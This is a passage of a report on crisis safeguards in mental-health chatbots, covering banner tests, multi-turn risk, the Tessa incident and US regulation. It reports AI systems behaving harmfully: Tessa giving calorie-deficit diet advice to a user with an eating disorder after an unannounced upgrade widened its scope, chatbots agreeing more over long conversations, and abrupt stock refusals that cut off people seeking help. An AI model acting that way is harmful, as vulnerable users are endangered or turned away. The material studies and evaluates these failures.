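Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 crisis line, was not more likely to appear when the danger was clearer. Along with their triage tests, they ran 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. The banner appeared in only 4 of the cases and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10.

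One case involved a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results. The results did not make him any safer. They may have made the message look more like a routine medical question, but the researchers could not see how OpenAI's software determined whether to show the banner.

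The banner also appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for a patient who had not, even though having a method in mind is a sign of greater danger. A designer who tested only the patient without a method would have concluded that the guard worked.

These were written cases in an exam-style format, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a case describing an asthma emergency, it recommended emergency care in all 25 runs that allowed ordinary prose but in none of the 25 that required a single-letter answer. It is unclear whether the format also affects the banner.

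A company's own app may also have safeguards that are missing when another developer uses the same model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the API, which developers use to build their own products.

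For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the API. For the next most dangerous group, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%. Across all the questions, however, Gemini answered directly slightly more often on its website than through the API. The researchers added no instructions to the API requests, so a careful developer would probably get safer results. But a health service that uses the API can't rely on tests of the consumer app, because the same model may behave differently there.

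Specialised mental health apps are not reliably better than general chatbots at helping users in crisis. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* gave commercial AI apps an average of 24.9 points out of 65 for crisis support and rated none good. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 48% of the commercial chatbot apps in one set of tests never directed suicidal users to emergency services. General chatbots may give only part of the help needed. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that no agreed standard exists for how a generative chatbot should identify a crisis, so each developer decides what its guard has to catch.

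### Risk that builds over many turns

Most of these tests assess the reply to a single message. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that such tests miss people who get worse gradually. Over days or weeks, a user may sleep less, withdraw from friends and become more certain of a false belief. Meanwhile, the chatbot may agree a little more each time without any single reply being bad enough to fail a test.

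Their article is a viewpoint, not an experiment, but some evidence supports it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025, it published a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm with up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. Developers can therefore improve performance in long conversations, but a single-message test would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

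Even 40 turns is short compared with some real cases. Morrin and colleagues cite a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Many multi-turn tests stop at five turns, and two of the longer ones they describe stop at 10 and 12.

A check that reads messages one at a time can miss gradual risk even if it scores every message correctly. Suppose 1% of users are in danger, and each message from a particular user is twice as likely to come from someone in danger as from someone who is not. If the messages are independent evidence, the odds of danger after n of them are

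(1 / 99) × 2ⁿ

The probability is about 2% after one message, 14% after four, and 56% after seven. A check with an alert threshold of 10% would raise an alert at the fourth message if it kept a running total, but would never raise one if it scored each message separately.

Messages in a real conversation are not independent. A check that counted five complaints about the same bad night as five pieces of evidence would raise false alarms in long, harmless conversations. Designers therefore need whole conversations to set the threshold, and these are harder to collect and label than single messages.

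The model that checks each of Sona's transcripts also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it cannot raise an alert unless the current conversation contains evidence of risk. This prevents an old remark from triggering a call every day. However, a steady decline could go unnoticed if no single conversation contained enough evidence. The chatbot itself has instructions to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs appear together, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions.

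Scripts have an advantage when the warning sign is something the software can count. If a user reports taking two puffs of a blue inhaler on Monday, four on Tuesday and eight on Wednesday, ordinary code can store the numbers and send an approved warning when they rise too quickly. Clinicians would choose the limit, and the code would apply it the same way however many messages the user had sent. But the code can only count what users report, and it can't count a vague message such as "bit worse again".

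Morrin and colleagues also doubt that any check can determine a person's state from text alone. People in very different states can write similar words, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain, agitated or sleepless they are, and to link transcripts to health records if users consent. This would show whether a guard prevented harm, not only whether it produced the expected message.

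### When a guard cuts off help

According to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, the Hong Kong depression chatbot CARES-MDD looks for expressions such as "death" and "giving up" to determine when to replace the conversation with a hotline screen. If the software reacts to these words regardless of context, it will also interrupt someone grieving a parent's death or giving up smoking. That person loses the conversation when they may want it most, and may avoid the subject next time.

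Refusals can have a similar effect. When people disclosed suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o mini often said it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed, then suggested a professional. In the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, such replies were usually rated only partly appropriate, and the researchers worry that stock phrases could discourage people from seeking help again. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room. They cite research linking imposed endings in psychotherapy to poorer outcomes, but acknowledge that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

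False alarms do less harm when a guard adds help without stopping the conversation. Ash's banner appears alongside the chat, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago can see the crisis numbers and carry on talking. Suppose a missed case does 100 units of harm and needlessly replacing the conversation does 10. By the earlier threshold rule, a service should then act when the probability of danger is above about 9%. If an unneeded banner does only 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the service can warn many more people who might be in danger.

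But if the conversation stays open, the model may keep writing to someone in a real crisis. A hybrid system can avoid that risk by showing the banner and letting only the script continue. The person giving up smoking would see a helpline number they don't need, then get the approved advice on quitting. Someone in danger would see the same number and an approved question about whether they are safe.

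## Changes after launch and the rules that govern them

A trial or audit of a hybrid system shows how one combination of script, model, prompt and checks behaved. If a supplier changes any of them, users get a system that nobody has tested, often under the same name. This happened to Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, which originally had only prewritten replies. That earlier version had praised users for worrying answers.

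### How Tessa left its script

In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website to visitors at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had tested the scripted version in a clinical trial and considered it effective after a six-month follow-up. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the software company Cass (formerly X2AI) ran Tessa for NEDA, which did not pay for the service.

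Later that year, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the change was part of a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which could write new answers.

The first known complaint came in October 2022. NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating disorder organisation to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, says this text was prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, says her team did not write it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she does not know which incident he means.

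In May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline drew many more people to its chatbot, Tessa. Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) puts the increase at 600%. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, then asked for more detail. Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots of the conversation.

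Rauws told the Journal that Cass had limited the feature to authoritative sources and added disclaimers to its answers. The diet advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. But neither safeguard addressed the main danger, that the advice might reach someone with an eating disorder.

### Two accounts of responsibility

Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Both accounts could be true if the contract let Cass upgrade its software without asking, but neither news report quotes the contract.

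After the withdrawal, Thompson still told Yahoo Life that Tessa "was a closed system". This fits her claim that NEDA did not know about the upgrade, but it also suggests that the charity had no reliable way to find out what its chatbot could do.

### Version records, repeated tests and consent

A version record lists every part of the system that can affect a reply, along with who changed it and when. For a scripted chatbot, those parts are mainly the approved replies and the rules for choosing among them. Such a record would have shown whether the sentence about snacks was in the script and, if so, who put it there.

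A hybrid system needs a longer change record because more of its parts can change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists parts that can change, including the model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, user interface and the logic connecting them. Guards therefore need version numbers too, and these should cover their word lists and thresholds. If an input check's threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the check may miss more emergencies even though the model is the same. Storing the version numbers with each reply lets staff trace which settings produced it.

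Repeated tests would have detected the Tessa upgrade even if nobody had announced it. When a chatbot's answers are fixed, ordinary code can compare every outgoing reply with the approved list and raise an alarm at the first one that isn't on it. NEDA could have run this check with only the transcripts and the list.

Generated replies have no such list to match, so the service has to rerun a set of test messages after each change and judge the answers. For an emergency check, this set is the usual 300 or so emergency messages, because with far fewer the service could easily miss a decline in performance.

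Consent to changes means the supplier describes an update and the service approves it before users see it. The service also needs a way to refuse, such as keeping the old version or switching to the script alone. Otherwise, it may have to accept an update when a model company retires the old model, as OpenAI did with the model that produced most of the generated text in the Woebot trial.

### How the FDA treats scripts and generated text

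The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease can be a device, but software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to any disease, is not. This is true whether people or a language model write the replies. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) notes that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, without FDA review.

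How the software produces its replies matters more once the FDA reviews it. By November 2025, the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. For such treatments used alongside usual care, the rules already require checks that the software works, a hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. A generative system is harder to assess because its possible outputs are unlimited and its model may change after approval. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none with generative AI.

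### The advisory committee's discussion

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about generative AI devices for mental health. Its main example was a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members thought such a device could shorten waits and reach more people, but might miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice.

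The committee wanted trials before approval to use stronger comparisons than a waiting list and to exclude as few patients as possible. It wanted researchers to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and to report how often the device missed safety problems. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision and move in steps to more independent use. Neither the Therabot trial nor the Woebot trial meets these standards, because the first used a waiting list and the second excluded people with suicidal plans.

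The committee wanted companies to monitor approved products for drift (a change in performance over time), overuse and "scope creep", when a product starts doing things beyond its approved purpose. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm. Tessa's move from a fixed prevention programme to answering open questions about food is an example of scope creep.

Speakers disagreed about how much could wait until after approval. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the FDA should examine drift before approval because it too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said that constantly changing systems were nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher behind Therabot, wanted developers to keep testing their own systems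 and the FDA to audit their methods. His proposal is more practical, but an audit of the process could miss a bad update if the developer's tests were weak.

The committee saw over-the-counter sale as riskier than prescription use. For people with an existing diagnosis, members would consider over-the-counter sale only if the depression was mild. They thought current AI could not reliably diagnose a new user, partly because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts. They also wanted much stronger evidence for products aimed at children and adolescents.

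### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health had retired its app on 30 June 2025, about four months before the meeting. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company raised $90 million in one funding round in 2021. That year, the FDA gave a Woebot product for postnatal depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up the review of promising devices.

The founder, Alison Darcy, told the news outlet STAT that she blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, according to Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. Those requirements were a problem even before Woebot tried to add generative AI. Adding it was also difficult because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on language models.

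This is a founder's account of her own company's decision, and other business pressures may have contributed. Still, the account suggests that keeping a chatbot scripted was not enough to make authorisation affordable. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid FDA regulation.

Yara AI's founder, Joe Braidwood, gave the opposite reason for shutting down his generative wellness chatbot. He had concluded that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis uses it, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025).

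### What the FDA has done since

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the agency had loosened some limits on what counts as a wellness product but had not changed how it regulates software that is a medical device.

The FDA has also started a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from real patients without first getting marketing authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Limbic says in a statement published by City AM that licensed clinicians will supervise each patient's care throughout.

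An FDA discussion paper on generative devices, published on 18 August 2026, proposes rating each function by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes four levels of activity, from giving information to acting without supervision. A paragraph on how inhalers work would rank low. A generated reply telling someone whether to call an ambulance would rank higher because it directs the user's actions and a mistake could be fatal. The FDA is also considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a reply any less directive. That question applies to Tessa's diet advice.

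The paper suggests testing with benchmarks, followed by some form of clinical confirmation. One option is shadow deployment, in which the system processes real patients' messages but its answers do not affect their care. A service could also test an upgrade this way, as long as the existing version kept answering users.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept less certainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Some users would also meet faults that longer testing might have found, so the monitoring would have to detect harm quickly. Ash's audit shows how hard that is, since nobody read the conversations that the automatic judge had not flagged.

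Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, a device maker would have to evaluate its finished product even if another company supplied the model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA wants ideas for contracts and technical controls that would help device makers detect and respond to model updates. Model companies could also voluntarily send the agency confidential information about their systems.

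The predetermined change control plan, an existing tool, may help. In its application, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without applying again. Such a plan suits planned revisions of approved replies better than open-ended model updates. For example, a plan that covered new wording for Tessa's script would not have covered a feature that generated its own answers.

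The discussion paper is not binding. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Covington warns that formal guidance could be months or years away.

### State laws on crises and AI therapy

American states have moved faster. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) found 18 laws in 16 states as of 25 October 2026. Most require companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user, to disclose that they are AI and refer people in crisis to help. The others restrict or regulate AI therapy.

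The table shows how some of the main laws affect a hybrid. Whether a wholly scripted chatbot counts as AI depends on each law's definition.

| Law | What it requires or forbids | Part of a hybrid it affects |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have a suicide and self-harm protocol and disclose that they are AI | Crisis detection, crisis replies and a fixed notice |
| California, AB 489 | AI must not pose as a doctor, nurse or therapist | The chatbot's name and every reply, approved or generated |
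| New York | Chatbots must detect possible self-harm, refer users to crisis services and say they are not human | An input check, a crisis reply and a fixed notice |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal if they disclose that they are AI | A fixed notice |
| Tennessee | Nobody may present AI as a therapist | The chatbot's name, marketing and replies |
| Nevada | AI providers must not offer mental health chatbots or claim that AI can provide psychotherapy | The whole product, if it is a mental health chatbot |
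| Illinois, 2025 act | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Any part that delivers therapy |

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) explains that the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, and those that neither keep up a relationship nor meet social or emotional needs. An asthma service that only answers questions would probably fall outside it. Even a chatbot the law covers could have the required protocol and still miss the message about the blue inhaler, because the protocol concerns suicide and self-harm.

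From 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report on their crisis referrals and protocols each year, so they will need to record when their guards send someone to a crisis service. But a count of referrals does not include the people the guards missed.

In Illinois, a chatbot that offers psychotherapy would probably be illegal even if clinicians approved its script in advance, because no professional would be treating the user. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) says that Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont have taken a similar approach. Colorado forbids companies from presenting AI as a therapist and will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, but it does not ban the chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes both Colorado and Tennessee, although according to the Review neither state has a complete ban.

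A stricter California bill, SB 903, would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots and limited how far clinicians could rely on AI. Supporters said it would keep clinicians involved in care, while opponents said it would make clinicians keep signing off on even routine AI activity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 as too broad but invited a narrower version.

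The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override much of the states' AI regulation (National Law Review, *Today's Goldilocks Problem*, 2026).

### Protection or displacement

Supporters of strict rules argue that people in serious distress need a professional who is accountable for their care. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told Chatlani that he had met families whose children died after conversations with chatbots (*AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*). Users also cannot easily judge whether a product is safe, and someone who starts with a mild problem may later be in crisis. A ban protects such users without relying on a classifier to detect the change.

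The argument against bans is that they remove specialised products while people keep using general chatbots. KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, in which one in six American adults, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29, had used AI for mental health information or advice in the previous year. A general chatbot may have no script, approved replies or clinician, and MedTech Dive notes that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit.

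Some of those making this argument have a commercial interest in it. Wysa, which sells a mental health chatbot, wrote the KESQ article. At the FDA meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued against overly prescriptive rules for wellness products. The survey shows that many people use AI for mental health, but it does not establish whether a ban makes more of them turn to a general chatbot.

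The effect of a ban depends on where users go next. Let h_s be the rate of serious harm among people using the specialised chatbot, h_g the rate if they used a general one, and h_0 the rate if they used neither. If a share d of users switch to a general chatbot and the rest use none, the ban reduces harm when

d × h_g + (1 − d) × h_0 < h_s

If the harm rate were 2 per 1,000 for users of the specialised chatbot (h_s), 5 for users of a general one and 1 for people using neither (h_0), the ban would help only if fewer than a quarter of users switched to a general chatbot. These rates are invented, and the real h_0 could be very low if most people without a chatbot find a therapist. If they get no other support, h_0 could be higher than h_s, and the ban would do harm even if nobody switched. Researchers could estimate d, the share of users who switch, by comparing chatbot use in Illinois and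 Nevada with use in similar states, before and after the laws took effect.

Switching would be less dangerous if crisis rules also applied to general chatbots. The companion laws may not cover these chatbots, because a general assistant is not designed as a companion, even if someone talks to it every night about feeling depressed. Mondaq notes that the line between companion and purely functional chatbots is not always clear.
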